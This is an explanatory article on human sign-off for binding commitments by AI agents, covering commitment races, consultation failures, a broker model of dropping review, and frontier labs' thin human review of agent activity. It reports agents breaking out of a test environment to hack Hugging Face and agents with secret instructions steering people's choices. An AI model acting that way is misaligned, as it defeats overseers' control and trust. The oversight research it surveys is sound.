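# Human approval of binding commitments by AI agents when rivals act faster

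## The proposal that a person must approve before an AI agent binds itself

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents already search the web, edit files, deal with other agents and make payments. Some of their actions, such as accepting an offer or promising a delivery date, bind the person or company they act for. One proposed safeguard is to require human approval for these actions. The agent may look for, negotiate and recommend a deal, but the deal does not take effect until a named person approves it.

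The proposal comes partly from ordinary caution about software that can spend money and partly from research on conflict between advanced AI systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. The research on conflict addresses the fear that two agents, each acting for a different side, will bind themselves to incompatible demands or threats and be unable to back down. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers whether an AI could avoid this outcome by checking with its overseers before binding itself, and concludes that this would not always work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI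 that matches people across most intellectual work.)

One doubt in both settings is that approval takes time, and a rival without the rule does not have to wait. Another is that the person who approves may do little more than click a button.

### Terms

A commitment is a step that limits what a party can do later, such as signing a twelve-month lease. A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other complies, as when a union says it will strike on Monday unless wages rise. A threat becomes a commitment only when backing down gets hard, for instance because the union's members have voted in public to walk out. Until then, the union may be bluffing and can still choose not to strike.

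A commitment is irrevocable when the party that made it cannot undo it on any terms it would accept. A hotel booking with a small cancellation fee is revocable. A house sale is irrevocable for the seller once the new owner has moved in and does not want to sell. Because the definition depends on what the party would accept, the same penalty clause can make a commitment irrevocable for a small firm but not for a large one.

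The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, as a homeowner is the principal of an estate agent. An AI agent may have several. The company Anthropic names three kinds in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. If Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, that other agent is not a principal, and Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Because there may be several principals, a sign-off rule has to specify which one must approve. Anthropic notes that operators often do not follow a conversation as it happens, and that some deployments are automated pipelines with no user present, so the choice is not always obvious.

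Human sign-off is the rule that a commitment does not take effect until a named person approves it. A bank follows this rule when it holds a large transfer until the customer confirms by telephone. The approval delay is the time between when the agent is ready to commit and when the person decides. In the bank example, the delay lasts until the customer picks up the phone and gives an answer.

### Approving an act and being able to stop it

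People use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that work differently under time pressure. IMDA describes a range. At one end, a person reviews and approves every action. Further along, the agent asks for approval only at significant or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the other end, the agent acts without asking and the person observes, perhaps auditing the record afterwards.

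Approving differs from supervising in what happens if the person does nothing. If the bank's customer never answers the telephone, the money stays where it is. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is supervising, because the car keeps moving unless the instructor acts. In its constitution, Anthropic relies on this kind of supervision when it asks Claude to comply with any genuine request from the company to pause or stop. Its reasons are that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that the power to call a halt is an important safety mechanism.

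Being able to stop an agent partway through suits long tasks made of small, reversible steps. It helps much less with an irrevocable commitment, because all the harm can happen at the moment of signing, and a supervisor who notices a second later is too late to prevent it. This is the case for requiring approval in advance. The reason to require it only for selected steps is that, as IMDA accepts, continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale.

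### Chicken and the race to commit

The game of Chicken is the standard illustration of why someone might hurry to make a commitment they cannot undo. Two drivers, Anna and Ben, speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. In each cell of the table below, Anna's payoff comes first and Ben's second. The numbers are arbitrary except for their order.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
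|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Anna goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Anna does better to swerve if she is sure that Ben will go straight, and to go straight if she is sure that he will swerve. So she pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Ben can see it. She can no longer swerve, so Ben will get −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight. He swerves, and Anna has gained by giving up one of her options.

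But Ben may have thrown out his own wheel a moment earlier, unseen. Call the probability of that *q*. If Anna throws out hers, she gets +1 with probability 1 − *q* and −10 with probability *q*, an average of 1 − 11*q*. If she keeps it and watches, she swerves and gets −1 if Ben has committed. Suppose that otherwise both swerve and get 0, so her average is −*q*. Throwing out the wheel then gives her the better average whenever *q* is below one in ten. Each driver therefore wants to act early, while the other has probably not acted yet, and because both can work this out, *q* does not stay small. In a commitment race such as this one, each side gains by binding itself before the other does, so all of them bind themselves too early.

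Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could fall into commitment races. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to history, so they treat bad options the same whether they arose by accident or somebody arranged them. Such an agent will threaten a victim who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats unless it expects that doing so will attract more of them. When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other. Concern for reputation restrains them while the stakes are low, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow. Kokotajlo doubts that it would still restrain them if a single encounter mattered enough.

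Such an agent has a reason to wait, because it would like to learn more before doing anything drastic. But it also wants to commit before its rivals do, so it commits sooner than it otherwise would. Kokotajlo therefore answers the objection that a clever AI would never bind itself so stupidly by pointing out that the AI may make the commitment before it becomes clever and still be bound by it afterward.

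In his own example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other AI uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and one side has no use for more than 50. Nash gives 50 to each, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives about 67 to the side that can use everything and 33 to the other. A demand for 67 is then fair under Kalai-Smorodinsky but bullying under Nash, and two parties who have bound themselves to different standards end up at war, each believing it is in the right.

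How seriously to take this depends a good deal on whether AIs can make commitments that others believe. Kokotajlo thinks this will be easier for AIs than for people, since an AI could alter its own code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of mechanisms that AIs might use, gives reasons for doubt. Systems trained by current methods may be as opaque to each other as human brains are, and simple automatic devices, which outsiders can understand, cannot express a complicated deal. The survey also finds that promises to cooperate are easier to make credible than threats, because the other side has to do work to check a commitment, and the victim of a threat has no reason to help. Lawyers, for example, will not draft an enforceable contract binding a kidnapper to kill the hostages. Crude automatic retaliation is an exception, since it suits threats rather well. Credibility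 is rarely a problem for everyday purchases, because courts enforce the contracts.

Not every agent has to lose to an opponent that commits early. Suppose two parties will split 10 dollars or get nothing, and one has bound itself to demand 6. The other thinks 5 is fair, and agrees to the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, so it has gained nothing by binding itself early. But under this policy both parties get nothing about one time in six, and an opponent that bound itself before hearing of the policy will not change course. Kokotajlo described his claims as "weakly held" and was not certain that the problem is a big one. It seems safest to treat commitment races as a real pressure on some kinds of agent, but not all.

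### First to learn, not first by the clock

In Kokotajlo's argument, whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knows when it chooses, not on clock time, and this matters a great deal for human sign-off. Each agent learns about the others in its own sequence and makes choices along the way. An agent is "later" than a rival's commitment if it already knew of that commitment when it chose.

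An approval delay loses a commitment race only if the approver learns of the rival's commitment before deciding. Suppose a company's agent is ready at noon to lock in a demand, and the approver answers at one o'clock. If no news of the rival arrives in between, the delay makes no difference. If news arrives at half past twelve that the rival has committed, the approver has to decide with that commitment already in place, and the company has become second. An approver who ignored anything that arrived after noon would keep the company's place in the race, but would also throw away much of the reason for asking a person.

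A rival can exploit the approval requirement without being especially quick. If it knows that someone at the company will always read the latest news before deciding, it has a strong reason to commit first to influence that person's decision.

Speed matters directly in another kind of contest. When a seller has one item left and takes the first valid acceptance, a buyer who pauses for approval loses to one who does not, regardless of what either knows about the other. The disadvantage of waiting is obvious in this case, and it gives each competitor its own reason to drop approval.

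### Two demands for 60 per cent

A more recent example comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each AI can verify the other's demand only some time after it is locked in, so both may lock in 60 per cent before either sees what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can lower its own.

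The obvious remedy is to make the demand conditional, for example by asking for 60 per cent unless the other side turns out to have locked in something incompatible. In a footnote to the agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough. Each AI may prefer to leave out the escape clause because it expects a rival who sees the clause to exploit it by demanding more. The same reasoning applies to human approval, because a person who looks at the other side's demand before approving works much like an escape clause.

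Whether sign-off would have prevented the clash depends on what each side can see while the request waits. If the two proposed demands sit in private queues, two people can each approve a demand for 60 per cent as easily as two programs can, and the delay only postpones the clash. If both proposals are visible during the wait, either approver can add them up before anything binds.

### Six ways for consultation to fail

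Researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Such an AI might seem unable to blunder into a conflict that its principal would hate. Because it tries to find out what the principal wants, it should ask, especially before doing something it cannot undo.

Clifton and colleagues accept that an AI agent should consult its principal before binding itself, and they examine what could still go wrong. On their account, an intent-aligned AI gets into an unendorsed conflict only if it lacks some skill needed for cooperation or misreads its principal's preferences, and if consultation also fails to catch the mistake. A conflict is unendorsed if the principal would not have endorsed it on reflection at the time of deployment, even if the principal approves it later. Clifton and colleagues give six conditions under which consultation fails.

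The overseers may be absent, as when a shipping agent reaches a deadline while the only manager with authority to sign is in hospital. They may also be available but have too little time, as when the other side completes its move in seconds and the manager needs ten minutes to understand the question.

Corrupted values are harder to spot because the approval looks normal. A director who has spent months in a bitter dispute, reading a one-sided briefing every morning, might approve a ruinous lawsuit that the same director would have rejected at the start. The agent would have asked for approval and received a prompt, sincere answer. Clifton and colleagues can count this as a failure only because they judge the decision by what the director would have endorsed when the agent was deployed.

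An agent with false confidence does not ask its principal, because it is sure of an answer that is wrong. For example, after seeing its principal drop a dozen late suppliers, it cancels a thirteenth late supplier's contract without asking, but this is the one supplier the principal cannot replace.

Overseers may also choose to delegate fully as a commitment device. If a rival knows that a person can still call off a threat, the rival can try to persuade or pressure that person. So the person hands the whole decision to the agent and makes sure that everybody knows it. Companies use a milder version of this. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a firm in its market rather than protect its profit margins, which makes the manager's promise to fight off a newcomer more believable.

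The last condition is that a bad design is already locked in. For example, developers might build an agent to retaliate automatically against any broken agreement, and leave no way to change this after release. Even if the agent faithfully consults its overseers about everything else, the commitment that matters was in place before the first consultation.

A sign-off rule is stricter than a habit of consulting, and it handles some of these failures better than others. The agent no longer decides whether to ask, so false confidence does much less harm, provided that the system recognises the step as a commitment. Absence and lack of time lead to missed opportunities instead of reckless acts. The rule does nothing against corrupted values. It also doesn't prevent a locked-in design, unless somebody thinks of treating the agent's release as a commitment that needs approval. Full delegation is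 a decision to abandon the rule, made by the people it was supposed to put in charge.

### An approval clause that backfires

Failing to act is usually less harmful than acting wrongly. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This is sensible for payments, since paying late tends to do less harm than paying the wrong party. But DiGiovanni describes an extreme case in which the same default does lasting damage.

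DiGiovanni's agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. In one of these, the surrogate goal, an agent designs its successor to care about some new thing slightly more than about the original goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will target the new thing. The successor gives in to threats no more readily than the original agent would, but if someone carries out a threat, the damage falls on something the original agent never valued.

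Suppose that developers, worried about misalignment, forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity. Nobody is left to give approval, so the AI cannot adopt a surrogate goal, and its later conflicts are more destructive than necessary. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for when the change is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot check with humans.

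The exception seems to have little downside when it applies only after human extinction. Similar exceptions in other clauses would be riskier, because they would reward anyone who can make the humans unreachable or persuade the agent that they are. This would matter a lot in, for example, a purchasing system that treats people as unreachable if they don't reply within a minute.

DiGiovanni also worries that measures against hasty commitments could delay helpful ones, such as surrogate goals, which arguably work only if an agent adopts them before its other bargaining commitments. A rule that treats all irrevocable commitments alike delays peace offers as much as threats.

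### Two tests

Human sign-off protects people in a given setting only if the parties follow the approval rule even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and the approver exercises judgement.

Rivals can affect whether a party keeps the approval rule. The party may drop approval openly, delegate it away, or redefine its commitments until none of them needs a signature. Whether a reviewer exercises judgement is harder to observe from outside, since careful and careless approvals leave the same signature. The most direct measure is the catch rate, the share of bad commitments that the reviewer stops. If it is close to zero even though bad commitments reach the reviewer, the reviewer is probably rubber-stamping, which means approving without exercising judgement. Causes of rubber-stamping include approval fatigue (the decline in attention as requests pile up), ignorance of the subject, and fear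 of a superior.

The tests conflict. If a firm cuts the approval delay to two seconds, the rule hardly hinders it, but nobody has time to read what they approve. A week allows careful review, but the offer may lapse before the approver answers.

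## Why competitors drop human approval: the case of AI developers

A firm that drops human sign-off acts faster but takes on more risk. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what its rivals do, as a small model with invented numbers shows. AI developers are a good real case to compare with the model because they compete hard, use their own agents heavily, and have published a fair amount about how much of the agents' work people still check.

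### A model with two firms

Two freight brokers have AI agents that accept shipping contracts. A contract is worth *v* to the broker that wins it. Some contracts contain a mistake, such as an impossible delivery date, and without review these mistakes cost the broker an average of *h* per contract. A human reviewer can correct mistakes without losing the contract, which prevents a share *c* of that harm. But review takes time, and customers choose the first valid acceptance, so a broker that keeps review loses every contract to a rival that has dropped it. If both keep review or both drop it, they are equally fast and each wins half the contracts.

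When both brokers keep review, each earns (*v* − (1 − *c*)*h*)/2 per contract on offer. When both drop it, each earns (*v* − *h*)/2. When only one drops it, that broker earns *v* − *h* and the other earns nothing.

If a broker's rival keeps review, the broker earns more by dropping review when *v* − *h* > (*v* − (1 − *c*)*h*)/2, which simplifies to *v* > (1 + *c*)*h*. If the rival has dropped review, a broker that keeps it earns nothing, so the broker earns more by dropping it whenever (*v* − *h*)/2 > 0, or *v* > *h*.

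If *v* is greater than (1 + *c*)*h*, dropping review is dominant, meaning that a broker does better to drop it whatever its rival does. If *v* is between *h* and (1 + *c*)*h*, each broker does better to do what the other does, so "all keep" and "all drop" are both stable. If *v* is less than *h*, keeping review is dominant, because an unreviewed contract loses money on average and a broker does better to leave it to its rival.

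The table shows one example of each, with *v* = 10 and *c* = 0.9.

| Harm *h* | Both keep review | One drops it | Both drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 each | 6 for the dropper, 0 for the keeper | 3 each |
| 6 | 4.7 each | 4 for the dropper, 0 for the keeper | 2 each |
| 12 | 4.4 each | −2 for the dropper, 0 for the keeper | −1 each |

With *h* = 4, the brokers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 3 each instead of 4.8.

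With *h* = 6, a broker that drops review while its rival still reviews earns 4 instead of 4.7. If the rival has already dropped it, doing the same earns 2 instead of nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival still reviews, keeping review earns 4.7*p* on average and dropping it earns 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so keeping it is better only when *p* is above about 0.74. A broker that is 70 per cent sure that its rival still reviews would therefore drop review, even though both would prefer that neither did. A rumour that one broker has dropped review might be enough to make the other drop it too.

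### Weak review and harm to outsiders

The example so far has assumed a very good reviewer. If *c* is instead 0.136, a figure from research on permission prompts in coding agents, and *h* stays at 6, each broker earns about 2.4 when both keep review. A broker that drops it while its rival keeps it still earns 4. The middle case becomes a prisoner's dilemma because (1 + *c*)*h* has fallen from 11.4 to about 6.8, well below the contract's value of 10. With these values of *v* and *h*, "all keep" is stable only if reviewers catch more than two thirds of the harm.

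Rubber-stamping makes approval less useful and makes firms more likely to abandon it. Each broker loses only about 0.4 by moving from bad review to none. A firm that wants its industry to keep human approval therefore has a practical reason to make the approval good.

So far, the brokers have also paid for all of their own mistakes. Suppose instead that an unreviewed contract does 12 of harm, and the broker pays for a third of it while the rest falls on other people, such as drivers on the same roads. If review prevents the same share of the broker's losses as of other people's, the broker decides as though *h* were 4. Both brokers then drop review and earn 3 each, even though every contract brings in 10 and does 12 of harm. Neither would drop review if they had to pay for all the harm.

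### How much depends on speed

The most important assumption is that a broker that reviews loses every contract to one that does not. Suppose instead that it retains a share *k* of them, because some customers can wait or prefer a careful broker. With *h* = 4 and *c* = 0.9, dropping review against a careful rival earns 6(1 − *k*), which is less than the 4.8 from keeping it once *k* is above 0.2. Keeping review against a careless rival earns 9.6*k*, which is more than the 3 from dropping it once *k* is above about 0.31. If a third of the customers stayed with the careful broker, the dilemma would disappear, because keeping review would earn more whatever the rival did. The pessimistic result therefore requires a market in which the fastest firm wins nearly all the contracts.

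Having more competitors strengthens the incentive to drop review. With three equal brokers and *h* = 6, each earns about 3.1 if all keep review, but if only one drops it, that broker takes the whole market and earns 4.

The model also assumes that delay is the only drawback of review and that the brokers know *h* and *c* exactly. In practice, reviewers draw salaries, which gives firms another reason to drop them. Firms also have to guess at the harm, and they can easily underestimate a rare, large harm because years can pass without one.

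Finally, the brokers choose only once. If they met every month with *h* = 4, a broker that dropped review would gain 1.2 per contract until its rival noticed, then lose 1.8 per contract once the rival dropped review too. The threat of that loss might keep both brokers reviewing if each can tell whether the other still does, which is hard from outside.

### What AI companies have handed to their agents

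AI developers compete to build better models, and much of the work now consists of agents writing code and running experiments. The closest equivalent to an irrevocable commitment in this work is a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as approving an expensive training run, deploying a model, or loosening the oversight of agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles what the companies have published about how much of their work they have passed to AI. It looks separately at doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions.

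Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company was adding to its codebase.

People review very little of the agents' activity for signs of misbehaviour. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see 0.0001 per cent of the platform's agent activity or less. For OpenAI, they infer that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of internal coding sessions go to a person.

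These reviewers mostly look at work after the agent has done it, so they supervise rather than approve. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Reviewers could also fall behind. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 a week would take about two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

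Reading a tiny share could still be enough if the monitors pick the right 50 transcripts and the readers are good at spotting problems. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of whether both conditions hold. They suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Until companies run such tests and publish the results, outsiders cannot estimate *c* for them.

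The report's detailed section finds that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, with some early signs of change, although its executive summary describes safety assessments and deployment decisions as increasingly in the hands of agents. One of these early signs is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the output, so it gives agents less authority than approving a release would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes people deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

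By late 2026, the companies seem to have handed AI most of the work and nearly all of the routine safety review, but kept the largest decisions. Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect to remove the last human step in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has a milder goal for March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

Requiring human approval does not guarantee that a person really makes the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The agents' influence is hard to measure without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option unaided. But the result is a reason to ask companies how their approvers form a judgement, as well as which decisions they approve.

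### Why the remaining human steps get more expensive

Pistillo and colleagues explain the pressure to remove people with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of waiting for approvals. Removing the approvals would save a tenth of the time. If agents do the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours, more than half of it spent on approvals. Removing them would then cut the project to 9 hours, making it more than twice as fast. The approvals take no longer than before, but the company loses much more progress while waiting for them.

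There is some evidence of this inside the companies. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would finish in a fifth of the time. Dropping approval could save at most that much, since an agent may also be waiting for its next instruction or for someone who is away. The number of agents is growing too. OpenAI measured 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work in its research organisation in mid-August 2026, and 5.7 by November.

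Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that engineers had let through and that caused past incidents on its claude.ai website. Automated review can therefore add to what people catch, and moving a check to an AI does not always mean losing it. The test does not show how many bugs the tool would miss that a careful person would find.

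In the brokers' market, faster agents would reduce *k*, the share of contracts that a careful broker keeps. A ten-minute approval hardly matters when both sides take a week to prepare an offer, but it may determine who wins every contract when they take a minute.

### Is competition to blame?

A company with no rivals would also want to stop its agents sitting idle, so none of these figures proves that competition is the cause. Statements by people in the industry about their own situation are better evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories say no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

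The employees were writing about the pace of development in general, and approval delays are only part of that. "We can't stop unless they do" is also a convenient belief for a company's staff. But these employees were asking for limits on their own employers, which people don't usually do for convenience.

Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. The same is true of the brokers when *h* is 6, yet their situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. A broker that reviews alone earns nothing whether or not the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma only if each would speed up even if it knew that all the others were holding back.

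Anthropic gives evidence for both answers to this question. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, which is how a broker behaves when *h* is 6. But it also sees an enormous incentive to defect quietly, because whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead, and that is how a broker reasons when *h* is 4. Reliable checks between companies could be enough if the first description is right, but if the second is right, somebody also has to penalize defection or impose a common pause on everyone at once.

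The large prize supports the second description. Anthropic has written elsewhere that an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. In the brokers' market with *h* = 6 and *c* = 0.9, raising *v* from 10 to 12 makes dropping review dominant.

People in the industry do not think the possible harm is small, either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If *v* and *h* are both large, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the harm. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the companies take the risks while the consequences may fall on the public. AI development therefore looks rather like the version of the model in which brokers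 pay for only a third of the damage.

### When other people stop checking

The same pressure can act on individuals. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) asks what happens when many people each decide how carefully to check AI output before using it. The paper is theoretical, with no data, and concerns users rather than firms.

In its central game, each of two players either verifies AI output when the task requires it or delegates as much as possible and accepts whatever works. A player does best by delegating while the other verifies, second best when both verify, third best when both delegate, and worst by verifying alone. The brokers' payoffs follow the same order when *h* is 4 (6, 4.8, 3, 0). But Hila assumes this order, whereas in the brokers' market it depends on the value of the deal, the harm and the quality of review. For small groups such as a start-up,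 the paper uses a second game in which people mainly want to match each other's standards. This is closer to the brokers' situation when *h* is 6. Hila argues that members can settle on a standard by talking, because explicit discussion creates obligations.

Hila describes three states in which a whole population might settle:

- In delegation lock-in, people who would rather verify give it up, because they fall behind once most others have stopped.
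- In stratified assurance, a persistent minority goes on checking and prevents a complete slide.
- In high-integrity provenance, institutions change the payoffs with audits, penalties and rules about disclosing where work came from.

A formula for the benefit of delegating shows how lock-in could last even while the work gets worse:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P*(*n*) is the quality of what they get, *C* is the effort it takes them, and *r* is the gain to each from every additional person who does things the same way. Past some level of adoption, quality falls as *n* rises, because errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them. The benefit of delegating still grows as long as *r* is larger than the loss of quality per extra person divided by *C*. For example, if *C* is 1 and *r* is 0.03, the benefit to each person rises from 11 to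 12 as the number of delegators grows from 100 to 200, even if quality falls from 8 to 6.

The brokers' model has no equivalent of *r*, which may make a return to human review look too easy. A company whose tools, schedules and staffing are all built around automated review would find it expensive to bring people back, even if its rivals did the same. Hila notes, however, that lock-in can become unstable when undetected errors pile up and nobody can tell good products from bad.

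### Do careful firms get rewarded?

The outlook may be less bleak if customers, staff and courts reward firms for being careful. Careful firms would then lose fewer deals than in the model, and careless firms would pay for more of the harm they cause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract talent and others copy them. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect "sometimes" with customers and the media. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission, and he concedes that the commercial race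 to the bottom is "very real".

This testimony comes from an interested party, and its best evidence is about recruits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the effect but suspects it can mislead. A candidate who wants to seem a good fit for Anthropic will praise the practice whether or not they care about it, and the company they turn down may then overestimate how much recruits care. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low, and so thinks a race towards it would not achieve enough.

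Anthropic's commercial success is better, though limited, evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay against industry self-regulation, notes that the company is winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. So a reputation for caution has not ruined it. But customers may simply like its models, and the company has not succeeded by having people review every action, since its staff read about 50 flagged transcripts a week.

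OpenAI is one company that has accepted delay. After its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It tightened security further in August, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training it tracked fell by 59.2 per cent, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. This shows that a leading company will slow its most important project after a serious scare, and that doing so can set the company back less than it seems, because researchers find other uses for the machines. It is weak evidence about whether a company would accept the same delay every week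 without an incident.

The companies' own proposals suggest how far they think voluntary restraint can go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whether or not competitors follow. He does not offer to slow down alone. Instead, he wants companies to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, with government support, so that no developer has to sacrifice commercial advantage. A company can let in an evaluator without losing much time, but it would lose the race if it slowed down alone.

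Liability is the other possible incentive for care, since it punishes carelessness. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law. Both think liability is necessary but not enough, and Mowshowitz's reason is that the incentives are misaligned.

The brokers' numbers give a rough idea of how much liability would be needed. For the contract that does 12 of harm, with a review that catches 90 per cent of it, brokers who both review will keep doing so as long as each pays for at least 44 per cent of the harm it causes. If both have already dropped review, neither would bring it back alone unless the courts made it pay for more than 83 per cent. Preserving human approval therefore takes much less liability than restoring it. For the worst accidents, even full legal liability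 might not be enough, since a company cannot pay out more than it has.

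## Negotiators whose agreements need ratification

When the freight brokers waited, they lost contracts because their customers took the first valid acceptance. In a pay dispute or a peace settlement, each side mostly has to deal with the other, and they argue about terms, not about who answers first. A negotiator who needs approval from somebody at home may then get better terms than one who is free to sign.

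### An agent with a fixed limit

The classic argument for this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Refusing to go higher won't convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this must choose between $16,000 and no sale. The tactic fails if the seller has already made a binding commitment to take no less than $19,000.

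Union leaders can do something similar. If they want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60, they may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The leaders can then truthfully tell the employer that they can no longer call off a strike.

The board's absence matters a great deal in the house example. Schelling also considers a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can undo this by finding the third party and offering a small sum to cancel the bet. Such devices move part of the negotiation to another person, and they help only if that person is harder to reach or less willing to concede. Companies usually want the person who approves an AI agent's commitments to be easy to reach, unlike Schelling's board, so that person strengthens the agent's position only by being willing to refuse.

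### Dividing 100

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built a wider theory on this idea. He describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each must also persuade people at home to ratify the result. Ratification here means any decision, formal or informal, that is needed to endorse a deal or carry it out. For example, if a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Putnam calls the set of deals that the home side would ratify its "win-set".

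Suppose A and B are dividing 100. The table shows which shares A could get, depending on the least each side would ratify. The midpoint is only a convenient guess at where they would settle.

| A's side insists on | B's side insists on | Possible shares for A | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 | 60 |
| 75 | 30 | none | no deal |
| 55 | 55 | none | no deal |

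A ratifier who insists on 50 rules out the deals worst for A and raises A's expected share by 10, but one who insists on 75 rules out every deal B could accept. Two ratifiers who each want slightly more than half also prevent any deal, even though neither demand is extreme.

A usually has to guess how much B's side will insist on, so a moderately tough ratifier can serve A better than a very tough one. If B's side will insist on 30 with a probability of two thirds and 45 otherwise, and a failed negotiation is worth 30 to A, then A can expect 47.5 without a ratifier. A ratifier who insists on 50 raises this to 57.5, because a deal is possible in both cases. One who insists on 60 raises it only to about 53, because the talks then fail a third of the time.

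### Tests of the theory

Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, examined when the advantage holds, using a model in which both negotiators need approval. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither needed approval. But when the negotiators lack full information, the opposite can happen, and delay can leave both worse off.

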